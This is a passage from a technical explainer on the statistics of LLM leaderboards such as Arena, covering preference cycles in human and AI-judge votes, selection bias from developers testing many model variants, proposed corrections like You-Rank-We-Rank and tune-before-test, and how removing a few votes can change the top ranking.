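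Disagreement usually doesn't lead to a cycle, though. If each voter is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of three models, the probability of a cycle is 1/18 (about 6%) with three voters and about 9% with very many. The risk grows with the number of options. A bound in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) implies that three voters with random rankings have at least a 44% chance of producing a cycle among 30 answers. Real voters agree more than random ones do, so these figures are weak evidence about any actual leaderboard.

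A single judge's preferences can form a cycle if the judge uses different criteria for different pairs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, built test data this way from answers with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. One answer might beat a second on honesty, the second beat a third on helpfulness, and the third beat the first on honesty. Those cycles are artificial, so predicting them well doesn't show that people choose this way.

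Arena's votes don't show whether a cycle comes from individual users with inconsistent preferences or from disagreement between users, because hardly anyone compares three answers to the same question. Model pairs compared in different months also had different voters and prompts, which can create a cycle that doesn't exist in any single group's preferences.

### Counting circular triads

A circular triad is a set of three models in which each beats one of the others. If every pair has a winner, the number of circular triads among $m$ models depends only on how many rivals each model beats. With $s_i$ for the number of rivals that model $i$ beats, the count is

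$$d = \frac{m(m-1)(2m-1)}{12} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^2$$

In any triple without a cycle, exactly one model beats the other two. A model with $s$ wins is that model in $s(s-1)/2$ triples. Subtracting these from the total number of triples gives the formula. For example, if five models have 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 wins, the formula's first term is 15 and its second is 14, so there is one circular triad, the bottom three models.

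Kendall and Smith turned this count into a coefficient of consistency by dividing it by its largest possible value and subtracting the result from 1. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means a perfect order. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) extends it to competitors of unequal strength.

The classical test compares the number of circular triads with the number expected if a fair coin decided every pair. On average, a quarter of all triads would then be circular, with a variance of 3/16 of the number of triads. For 20 models, that is 285 circular triads out of 1,140, with a standard deviation of about 15. A much lower count shows that the results contain some order. With five models or fewer, even a count of zero isn't significant at the 5% level, because coin flips would produce it at least 11.7% of the time.

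Any serious leaderboard will pass this test easily. A table of 20 models with 60 circular triads would be 15 standard deviations below the coin-flip average, but the test wouldn't show whether those 60 came from noise. It is more useful to compare the table with what a consistent ranking plus noise would produce. This involves fitting Bradley–Terry, simulating the same number of votes on each pair from the fitted win rates, and counting the circular triads. Repeating the simulation a few thousand times shows whether the real count is higher than 95% of the simulated ones.

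A particular cycle is established only if all three of its majorities are statistically significant, because reversing any one of them breaks the cycle. The cycle in Arena's 2024 table fails this test. If the models in each pair were equal, a majority at least as large as the one observed would occur roughly 10% of the time for Claude 2.1 over Gemini Pro, 3% for Gemini Pro over GPT-3.5 Turbo and 37% for GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 2.1. Even a 55% majority needs about 270 votes to be significant at the 5% level. Anyone who searches hundreds of triples for a cycle needs a stricter threshold.

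Failing to find a cycle doesn't prove that the models have a consistent order. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, reverses the burden of proof by assuming that no consistent order exists and asking whether the votes rule this out. The evidence from one pair with $n$ votes and a win rate of $p$ is

$$2n\left[\,p \ln 2p + (1-p)\ln 2(1-p)\,\right]$$

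If three models appear in the order A, B, C, reversing the result between A and C would create a cycle, and so would reversing both of the other results. For each triple, the test adds up the evidence against each change and keeps the smaller total. It then takes the lowest of these totals over all triples. A value above 4.23 confirms a consistent order at the 5% level, however many models there are. Exceeding 4.23 takes about 5,300 votes on each pair for three models spaced seven points apart. The test also needs the same number of votes on every pair, which Arena doesn't have.

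Missing pairs are a problem for the triad count too. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the share of circular triads among fully observed triples is an unbiased estimate of the overall share if the observed pairs are chosen at random. On Arena, models of similar strength are compared more often, so the estimate would probably overstate the share of circular triads.

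### A consistent order without additive scores

Many studies that report "intransitive" preferences actually test something stricter than the absence of cycles. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. How often A should beat C depends on the condition:

| Condition | A's win rate against C |
|---|---|
| No cycle (weak stochastic transitivity) | At least 50% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 60% |
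| Additive scores, as in Bradley–Terry | 69% |

If A wins 55%, the order A, B, C agrees with every majority, but no set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces the three win rates. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel made this distinction in a 2023 paper on Elo, arguing that real-world games are "transitive, not additive". *Game Arena* (2026) found a consistent order among eight language models that played 31,472 games of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. None of the 56 possible triples formed a cycle, and every ranking method the study compared gave the same order.

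Additivity can fail even when everyone agrees on which answers are better. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which A is better than B and B is better than C, but voters pay more attention to some pairs than to others. They easily notice the difference between B and C, so B wins 88% of those votes, while A wins only 60% against either rival. Bradley–Terry then ranks B first, although the majority picks the better answer in every pair. As with the clones in the earlier examples, the scoring method causes the error, and a majority rule avoids it.

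### Cycles in human votes

The cycles researchers have pointed out in Arena's votes, such as the one among GPT4All, RWKV and ChatGLM, depend on narrow majorities. There is stronger statistical evidence that Bradley–Terry scores don't fit the votes exactly.

Xing tested for cycles in 57,477 Arena battles between 64 models. Dropping ties, and then pairs with fewer than 100 remaining votes, left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Xing converted the win rates to log-odds, gave each model a score so that the score differences fitted the log-odds as closely as possible, and measured the share of variation the scores didn't explain. That share was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% in 2,000 simulations from a fitted Bradley–Terry model (p = 0.008). Counting ties as half wins raised the p-value to 0.06.

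Xing calls the leftover part "cyclic", but it can be large even when the majority preferences fit a single order. No single triple of models stood out from chance. The misfit was also small, roughly 0.0013 bits per vote after correcting for noise. That is about the loss from predicting 50% when the true win rate is 52%.

*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) also found that Bradley–Terry's misfit becomes easier to detect as the number of models grows. The study repeatedly split Arena votes into two random halves, fitted Bradley–Terry to one half and checked it against the other. For small groups of frequently compared models, about 10% of the splits exceeded the rejection threshold, not far above the 5% expected if Bradley–Terry fit the votes. With 21 models, about 60% did. The splits reuse the same votes, so they aren't independent tests.

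If cycles were common and large, a method that can represent them should predict new votes better than one that can't. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with a general preference model, which can represent cycles because it gives each AI model several numbers instead of one. They tested its predictions on votes held out from the two Arena datasets in their study of related models, using either a random sample, all the votes on certain pairs, or the most recent votes.

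The general preference model and the other flexible models that learned from votes alone predicted votes almost no better than plain Bradley–Terry. Bradley–Terry had an average log loss, a standard penalty for poor predictions, of about 1.05 per vote. The flexible models reduced this by at most 0.0002 overall, and they did worse than Bradley–Terry on pairs that were not in their training data.

This is good evidence against large, widespread cycles, but weaker evidence against cycles among close models. Knowing that an apparently even pair is really 51 to 49 improves the log loss by only 0.0002, so a cycle among three nearly equal models could easily go unnoticed in such a test. The result also may not apply to preferences between individual answers. On a dataset of such preferences, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) found that adding a cyclic component to a reward model improved its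 predictions over Bradley–Terry.

### Cycles in the choices of AI judges

Researchers can test an AI judge's consistency directly because they can ask it about the same answers as often as they like. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) did this with AlpacaEval, a benchmark of about 800 instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo each judged answers from every pair of models in four sets of three. Each judge compared the answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its preferences. They treated an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and also reported results without this rule.

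| Models compared | GPT-4 Turbo, with ties | GPT-4 Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5 Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| One strong, two close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Two close, one weak | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All three close | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

The figures are the share of instructions on which the judge was inconsistent. The figures with ties are much higher because they include cases such as A beating B while C ties with both. That is inconsistent in a strict sense, but it isn't a cycle, and can easily happen when differences are small. The figures without ties are the better measure of cycles, and all are far below the 25% that coin flips would give. The highest, 2.9%, has a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 4%.

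GPT-3.5 Turbo's low rate doesn't make it a good judge. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three preferences changed when the answers swapped places. Xu and colleagues suggest that its order was consistent because of other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to reason before choosing made it less sensitive to position but raised the number of inconsistent cases among the three close models from 23 to 47, not counting ties.

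The cycles disappeared when the researchers averaged GPT-4 Turbo's judgements over all the instructions. The overall win rates for 20 models contained no cycle in any of the 1,140 possible groups of three. When GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair only once, with the answers in random order, a cycle appeared among Qwen 1.5 72B, Yi 34B and Claude 3 Opus. Judging each pair in both orders is therefore an easy way to guard against such cycles.

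Even without cycles, the win rates were not additive, so AlpacaEval's ranking, which is based on how often each model beats one fixed baseline, can change with the choice of baseline. Only four of the 20 models kept the same rank with every baseline. Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry to the results raised the rank correlation with Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%, after adjusting both rankings for answer length.

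A single AI judge can also behave like a group of voters who disagree. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, cities by population and isotopes by half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw every pair in both orders and four wordings. The choices violated strong stochastic transitivity more than a single noisy ordering could explain, even when the wording and presentation order were fixed (p < 0.01 for every model and task).

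A mixture of several consistent orderings often predicted the choices better. The effective number of orderings ranged from one to almost five and was essentially one in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Some models seemed to use several orderings even for city populations, where there is a right answer, so conflicting values can't fully explain this.

Pokharel and colleagues counted circular triads when three small open-weight models decided which of two people should get housing or emergency care first. They used three sets of housing records and one of hospital patients. As the number of people grew, the share of circular triads stayed about the same. This is expected, because the smaller groups were random samples of the larger ones, but it means that a small random sample is enough to check a judge for cycles before running a full ranking.

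The Llama model had the fewest circular triads on all four datasets. The Qwen model's rankings varied least between runs on all four, even though it had the most circular triads on three of them. A judge whose preferences form cycles can therefore still produce a stable ranking. Neither stability nor a lack of cycles shows that the ranking is correct.

Average rates can also make cycles look rarer than they are for some questions. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) therefore counts cycles separately for each document and asks the judge about each pair three times. Each document has eight answers, which form 56 triples, so a rate of 3% would mean an average of about 1.7 cycles per document.

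### What a leaderboard should show

Cycles with narrow majorities make little difference to someone choosing a model. If two models split the votes 51 to 49, picking the less popular one disappoints two more users in every 100. Such cycles are also very hard to confirm, because confirming a 51% majority takes thousands of votes on that pair alone. When several models are within a few points of one another, the votes are usually not enough to distinguish a cycle from noise, and in either case the leaderboard has no good basis for ordering those models.

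Cycles matter more when the majorities are large or when they involve first place, which gets most of the publicity. In the Arena votes studied by Lanctot et al. and Khalaf et al., one model beat all the others, so cycles lower down didn't affect the winner. That may not hold when the leader is only a few points ahead.

Models in a cycle should share a place on the leaderboard. If at least one of the majorities could be due to chance, the leaderboard should mark the models as too close to rank, and its operators should run more battles on the pair with the weakest majority. If all three majorities are significant, it should say that the preferences are circular. The entry could read: "A, B and C share fourth place. A beats B 60%, B beats C 70%, C beats A 55%." With the number of votes beside each figure, a buyer choosing between A and C can look up that comparison directly. A site that must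 publish a single order should say which majority it overrules.

For larger cycles, *Soft Tournament Equilibrium* (2026) proposes reporting a set of leading models instead of forcing them into an order. One option is the top cycle, which is the top group described in the previous section. A narrower option is the uncovered set, which leaves out a model if some rival beats both it and every model it beats. The method identifies the right set reliably only if the error in every win rate is smaller than that rate's distance from 50%. Closely matched models often don't meet this condition, and one reversed result can add or remove several members. Leaderboard operators could resample voters many times and publish how often each model belongs to the set.

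Splitting the votes by language and type of prompt is also worthwhile. If A, B and C form a cycle overall but have one clear order on coding prompts and another on writing prompts, two separate rankings are more useful than a single ranking that ties all three.

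## Dealing with developers who submit many versions

Every score on a leaderboard includes some luck. If a developer enters several versions of a model and keeps only the best score, that score will usually be too high. This happens even without false votes and even when the Bradley–Terry model describes users perfectly. More votes shrink this gain, but entering copies that exploit disagreement between users helps the developer even with unlimited votes.

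### The best of several noisy scores

A model's score depends partly on which battles it happens to get. If its opponents are about as strong as it is, the standard error after $n$ votes is

$$\frac{400}{\ln 10}\times\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

points on Arena's scale. That is 6.3 points with 3,000 votes and 11 points with 1,000.

Suppose a developer enters identical copies of one model and each copy collects its own votes. The scores scatter around the same true value in a roughly normal distribution, and the highest of them is probably above it. This is the average excess:

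| Copies | Excess in standard errors | Points with 3,000 votes each | Points with 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 7.4 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.8 | 16.9 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14.3 | 24.7 |

The first few copies bring most of the gain. Five copies with 3,000 votes each add about seven points to the best copy's score, which was the gap between first and second place on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. Extra votes reduce this excess slowly, because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of votes. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds the same on benchmarks with fixed questions, where halving the winner's expected excess takes about four times as many tasks.

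### Private testing on Arena

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that a few large companies used this to try many versions and publish only the best. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates the number of hidden models from 5,864 battles run on Arena between January and March 2025, in which the anonymous models were asked who had built them. It attributes 27 to Meta, in the weeks before the release of Llama 4, and ten to Google. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard, and none were found from academic labs. The counts are approximate because models can be wrong about their maker, and some of Arena's own test systems identified themselves as ChatGPT. The paper's conference abstract adds that one provider tested 27 variants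 and then made one model public, in second place.

Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. The researchers also counted more models for Cohere than for those two companies, though they say Cohere had tested none before their study. Arena also promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several variants. The earlier wording had apparently left that unclear, which may be why small labs didn't do it.

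Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped. Each interval extended about 21 points either way, and with that much noise, two identical models will score at least 17 points apart roughly a quarter of the time. The gap is ordinary chance, as Arena said, but a developer who enters twice still benefits from such differences.

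A second test used two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B that Cohere had considered releasing. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so at least part of it probably reflects a real difference in quality.

### Unequal sampling

The third complaint was that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others'. Singh and colleagues sampled 100 to 200 battles a day and recorded the largest share of a day's battles in which any one of a company's models appeared. This was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, and about 3% for Reka, a startup, and Allen AI, a non-profit. The highest of many noisy daily figures overstates the usual rate, just as the best of several scores overstates a model's quality, but noise can't explain a tenfold difference.

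Arena answered that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that the biggest labs tend to have several of these. This is a reasonable way to run a website, but it leaves small developers with noisier scores and less data on what users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. Testing more variants also gives a developer more data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

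The two sides also disputed how much data went to open models. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% and gave 40.9% instead. Most of the difference comes from whether open-weight models count as open. In the current version of the study, fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data, and open-source and open-weight models together received 38.6%.

### How many points private testing is worth

The sharpest disagreement was over the size of the gain. The study's main text reports about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while its summary of the same simulation reports about 100 points from testing 10. Arena's own simulation gave about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

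Arena assumed that the variants were identical, so their scores differed only by luck. For this case, the appendix by Singh and colleagues gives an expected gain of 17.7 points, but it approximates the expected maximum of $N$ draws as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which is too high for 50 draws. The exact value gives 14.3 points. Ties could explain the remaining gap between 14 and 11 points. If 35% of votes are ties and each counts as half a win, scores vary less and the expected gain is 11.5 points.

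The larger figures assume that the variants really differ in quality. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies that their scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, Arena objected that the researchers had chosen this spread and that it determined the result. The two versions of Aya Vision 32B are consistent with such a spread, but one pair is little evidence.

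When variants differ in quality, the gain from choosing the highest-scoring one is part real quality and part luck. Suppose the true scores of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant collects 3,000 votes. The best observed score will then be about 47 points above the average variant's true score. About 43 of those points reflect the chosen variant's higher quality, and the other 4 are luck that new votes would remove. Singh and colleagues call the whole gain selection bias and note that it never disappears, but the part that remains is a real advantage with Arena's voters.

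Arena argues in its note that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is fair if all developers have the same opportunity. If two companies have equally good sets of 50 variants and only one can test all of them on Arena's users, that company will probably rank higher even after unlimited votes. Those users would prefer its model, though this could be because the tests selected for their tastes.

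### What fresh votes fix

Arena also argued that selection bias quickly goes to zero because the site keeps collecting votes after a model's release. New votes do remove the part of the score that came from luck, but how quickly depends on what happens to the test votes. If they stay in the data, the bias shrinks only in proportion to their share of the total. A 14.3-point excess from 3,000 test votes falls to 8.6 points after 2,000 new votes and to 1.4 points after 27,000. If Arena discarded the test votes at release, the excess would disappear at once, although the score would be less precise at first.

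In its reply, Arena said it planned to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, covers any model that collected votes before its release. The model's score is "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes. The policy doesn't specify how many votes are enough or whether Arena then drops the pre-release votes.

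All developers may still test several unreleased variants, within the system's capacity. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each, shares the results privately and then removes the variant from the site. A developer can withdraw an unreleased model during the test but can't withdraw a public one, whose score Arena will publish whatever the result. At least 20% of battles must be between public models only.

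Two newer rules make it harder to publish one model's score under another's name. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. It must also keep a listed model available for at least 30 days, up from two weeks under the previous version of the policy, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to take two stronger measures: publish every variant's score permanently, and set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time. Arena has adopted neither. Fresh votes deal with luck better than either measure would, provided Arena drops the old ones. Publishing the number of variants, which Arena already knows because it runs the tests, would still be useful because it would show how much a developer had selected for variants that appeal to Arena's voters.

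### Judging a lead when the number of versions is secret

An outsider who doesn't know how many versions a developer tried can still ask how many it would take to explain a lead. Suppose the top two models come from different companies and have 3,000 votes each. If the leading model was its developer's only entry, a 15-point lead is good evidence, at the usual 5% level, that it is better. If it was the best of 27, the lead must be about 26 points under the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of attempts.

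*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) refines this calculation for benchmarks where every model answers the same questions. Versions of one model tend to get the same questions right, so their scores rise and fall together, and the best one benefits less from luck. In the paper's examples, 27 related versions require the same margin as 5 to 19 independent ones. On Arena, each version gets different prompts and voters, so luck affects their scores more independently and the simple correction is more accurate.

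Versions of a model can give similar answers and still have different luck in their overall scores, even on a fixed benchmark. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on general knowledge and mathematics. The versions' right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.90 across all the questions, but their overall scores had a correlation of only 0.46. The versions agreed less on the mathematics test, which supplied about 91% of the noise in the overall score because it had far fewer questions but counted equally.

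They then examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed tests. In 394 cases, a model ranked just above one from another provider. Only three of these leads were significant even without allowing for hidden versions, so ordinary noise is enough to rule out most claims on a crowded leaderboard. The first-placed model's lead could remain significant with 13 to 17 hidden versions if their scores were as correlated as those they measured in public models. For the lead to remain significant with 27, the scores of any two versions would need a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after further corrections.

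### Copies on the public leaderboard

Even without private tests, a developer can gain from luck by publicly entering several copies of a model. Hays and colleagues study this case, assuming that Bradley–Terry is exactly right and that every pair of models has the same number of votes. Both assumptions favour Arena's method.

In their model, developers care about first place on various lists, such as all models, open-weight models or models below a certain price. Developer $i$ gives each list $L$ a weight $\nu_i(L)$, and the weights add up to 1. Its payoff from a ranking is

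$$u_i = \sum_L \nu_i(L)\times \begin{cases}1 & \text{if one of its models is first on } L\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This explains why companies enter models that can't win overall. Hays and colleagues cite the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, which were clearly weaker than its best closed models.

Submitting an extra copy of a model has two effects. The lottery-ticket effect is that the copy collects its own votes and so has its own chance of a lucky score, which always helps the developer. The new-competitor effect is that battles against the copy slightly change every other model's fitted score. This can help or hurt the developer, but the effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair.

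Their theorem gives conditions under which the first effect is larger. A model is competitive if, on lists that matter to its developer, it has a real chance of coming first and there is a real chance that none of the developer's models will. With enough models and enough votes per pair, entering another copy of a competitive model always raises the developer's expected payoff. The theorem doesn't give a number for either. A copy adds little if the model has no chance of coming first, or if one of the developer's models is almost certain to come first anyway.

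The gain can be large when models are evenly matched. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies instead of one, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

To estimate the effect on a real leaderboard, Hays and colleagues treated Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true scores and simulated new votes. They added between one and five copies of each model and recorded the rank of its best copy. Some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. The gains were largest on the leaderboards for coding, expert prompts and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair on average. The gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes per pair.

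Models near the top and bottom gained almost nothing from copies, because scores there are further apart and a top model has few places left to climb. Models gained most where scores were close together, so copies could mislead someone choosing among mid-ranked coding models more than someone who looks only at the overall leader.

### You-Rank-We-Rank

Arena could try to detect copies, but a developer can alter a model slightly to hide the resemblance. Hays and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need to know which models are copies. In You-Rank-We-Rank, each developer ranks its own models, and the leaderboard fits Bradley–Terry scores as usual. It then lowers any model's score that is higher than the score of a model its developer ranked above it:

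$$\text{corrected score of } j = \min\{\text{fitted scores of } j \text{ and of every model ranked above } j \text{ by its developer}\}$$

Suppose a developer enters a model P, an identical copy Q, and a smaller model R, and ranks them in that order. P and Q each have a true score of 1,400, and R has 1,350.

| Model | Fitted score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1,394 | 1,394 |
| Q | 1,408 | 1,394 |
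| R | 1,350 | 1,350 |

On the ordinary leaderboard, Q's lucky score puts the developer ahead of a rival with 1,400 points. After the correction, Q can't score higher than P, so the rival leads. If P had been lucky instead, it would have kept its 1,408 points, but the developer would have had the same chance of that by entering P alone. Because the developer has to choose its favourite before seeing the votes, the copy no longer gives it an extra chance at a lucky score.

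A similar system at ICML, a machine learning conference, asked authors to rank their own papers and averaged scores that contradicted an author's ranking. For copies of a model, averaging would leave half the gain in place. Here it would give P and Q 1,401 points each, still enough to beat the rival, so Hays and colleagues use the minimum instead.

They prove that with enough models and votes, no developer can gain more than a small amount compared with entering each distinct model once, however it ranks its own models. They also prove that if developers rank their models correctly, the largest error in any score can't increase. In the example, that error falls from 8 points to 6.

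In the simulations with Arena's scores, copies brought almost no benefit on average, although a few models gained up to about two places through the new-competitor effect. The rankings were also closer to the true order, often by tens of swaps between neighbouring models. This advantage remained when the developers' own rankings contained moderate mistakes, and disappeared only when those rankings had about as many pairs in the wrong order as there were models.

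The method disadvantages developers with many distinct models of similar quality. If two models are equally good, the one ranked second gets the lower of two noisy scores. With 3,000 votes each, its score is on average 3.6 points below its true score. The model ranked last of ten equally good ones would lose almost 10 points.

You-Rank-We-Rank also doesn't solve the problem of private testing. A developer that secretly tests 50 variants and releases one has only one model to rank, so no other score can limit that model's score. Hays and colleagues don't object to private tests, which can help developers learn how their models compare, as long as the public ranking uses only fresh votes.

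### When developers would misrank their own models

A developer can know the right order of its models and still have a reason to report a different one. Suppose its closed model has a true score of 1,405 and its open-weight model 1,400. The developer can't win the overall leaderboard but hopes to be first among open-weight models, where the best rival has 1,398 points. The fitted scores are 1,392 for its closed model and 1,403 for its open one.

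If the developer truthfully ranks the closed model first, the open model's score drops to 1,392 and it loses to the rival. If the developer ranks the open model first, that model keeps its score of 1,403 and wins. The false ranking prevents the closed model's unluckily low score from lowering the open model's. As votes accumulate, the incentive to misreport shrinks, but the method also becomes less necessary.

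Hays and colleagues offer a variant that applies the correction separately to each list. On the list of open-weight models, the correction ignores the closed model, so the open model keeps its 1,403 points even if the developer ranks its models honestly. They prove that under this variant, a developer that enters each model once cannot gain by submitting a false order, however few votes there are. But two models can appear in a different order on different lists, which users may find confusing. Here, the open model ranks above its rival among open-weight models but below it overall.

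Another variant deals with developers who rank their own models in the wrong order. If a developer ranks a 1,250-point model above a 1,400-point model, the basic method lowers the better model to 1,250 points, even with unlimited votes. The variant applies the developer's order only while the two models' confidence intervals overlap, so with enough votes the final ranking is correct whatever developers report. Its protection against copies is slightly weaker because it depends on the intervals being right.

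Models join a real leaderboard one at a time, which creates a harder problem. A developer could enter a copy, see its score, and then enter another ranked above the first. It could repeat this until a copy got a lucky score, and the earlier copies would not limit that copy's score. With five attempts at 3,000 votes each, this would restore the full gain of about seven points. Hays and colleagues leave this problem open. Until someone solves it, a leaderboard that adopts the method would also need to limit how often a developer can place a new model above its old ones.

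### Tuning a model for the leaderboard

Developers can also train a model specifically to do well on a leaderboard. To test how much this might help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They then had GPT-4o judge each version against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 Arena prompts.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
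|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled without any improvement in general knowledge. Arena objected that the test used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of its users, and so the experiment can't show how many points such training would add on the live site. But prompts recur, which makes old ones useful for training. In the data that Cohere received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

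*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) examines whether developers would ever stop tuning. It assumes that each developer's AI model has some underlying quality, and that the developer can raise the model's benchmark score by spending money on extra training. The developer's reward depends only on its rank. The paper proves that under current benchmarks there is generally no Nash equilibrium, meaning no set of choices in which every developer is doing the best it can, given what the others do.

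For example, two developers, A and B, compete for first place, which is worth 10. Second place is worth nothing, and A wins ties. Without tuning, A leads by 4 points, and each point of tuning costs 1. B can spend 5 to take first place, for a profit of 5. But A can then spend 1 to tie and win again, which wastes B's spending. B would then do better to spend nothing, and if it does, A can stop spending too, so the cycle can start again. No combination of spending is stable, and the ranking at any moment may depend on who tuned last.

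Chen and colleagues propose a solution called tune-before-test, in which the benchmark's organisers give every model the same training on the task before testing it. Since extra training helps less and less, a developer must then spend far more to overtake a better model. If overtaking A cost 12 in the example, B would have no reason to try and A no reason to defend its lead. The only equilibrium would be for neither to tune, and the better model would rank first. They prove a general version of this result under certain conditions on how training affects scores. On one benchmark, after 3,000 training steps for every model, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking.

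*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) studies a related problem, training on test data, which it treats as a form of manipulation in voting. Each dataset in a benchmark acts as a voter, and the developer has a limited budget for improving its model's position on some of them. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) studies how a shared leaderboard affects the variety of models that companies build. It cites theoretical work by Donahue and Raghavan in which ranking by ordinary win rate can push developers towards similar models, while some weighted win rates encourage them to specialise.

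Tune-before-test would be difficult to use on Arena. The organisers would need to train every model, including closed ones that companies offer only as a service. They would also have to decide what to train them on, since Arena's users bring their own prompts and there is no single task.

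## Measuring how few votes can change the ranking

Even if every developer enters only one model and every voter is honest, the order of two models can depend on a few votes. Researchers test this by looking for the smallest set of votes whose removal makes the two models swap places. Related calculations show how far dishonest voters could move a model in the ranking.

### Finding the most influential votes

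Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, since a dataset of 57,477 votes contains about 1.65 billion pairs of votes alone. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, use a shortcut:

1. Fit Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes and choose two models with close scores.
2. Estimate how much the gap between them would change without each vote.
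3. Sort the votes by this estimate and remove those that do most to keep the leader ahead.
4. Refit the scores to the remaining votes and check whether the models have swapped places.

The test for whether a few votes can change the top five compares models inside it with models outside it, starting with the pair that has the smallest gap. It takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

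*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* gives a formula for step 2. Let $x$ be the vote's row in the regression, with +1 for one model and −1 for the other. Let $r$ be the result (1 if the +1 model won, 0 if it lost) minus the predicted chance that it would win. Removing the vote changes the gap between models $i$ and $j$ by about

$$\Delta(\theta_i-\theta_j) \approx -r\,(e_i-e_j)^{\top}H^{-1}x$$

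where $e_i$ picks out model $i$'s score and $H$ measures how much information all the votes contain. Surprising results have the most influence. When a model with a 95% chance of winning loses, $r$ is −0.95, compared with −0.5 for a loss in an even battle.

The refit in step 4 means any swap the method reports is real. But the method can miss a smaller set of votes that would also cause a swap, because several votes may have a large effect together even if none does alone. The number it finds is therefore an upper limit on the smallest number needed.

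### How few votes it takes

In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, Huang and colleagues changed which model ranked first by removing two votes, or 0.003%. In both, the second-placed model, a version of GPT-4, had lost to a much weaker model, and without those losses it moved into first. One user had asked how to package Python code, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV. The researchers showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which judged that a typical user would have preferred GPT-4's each time.

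The two voters may have been careless, or they may have wanted something GPT-5.1 didn't account for. Either way, a strong model will lose some battles like these, and deleting only those losses would make its score too high.

| Data | Votes | Removals that change the leader | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
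| Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
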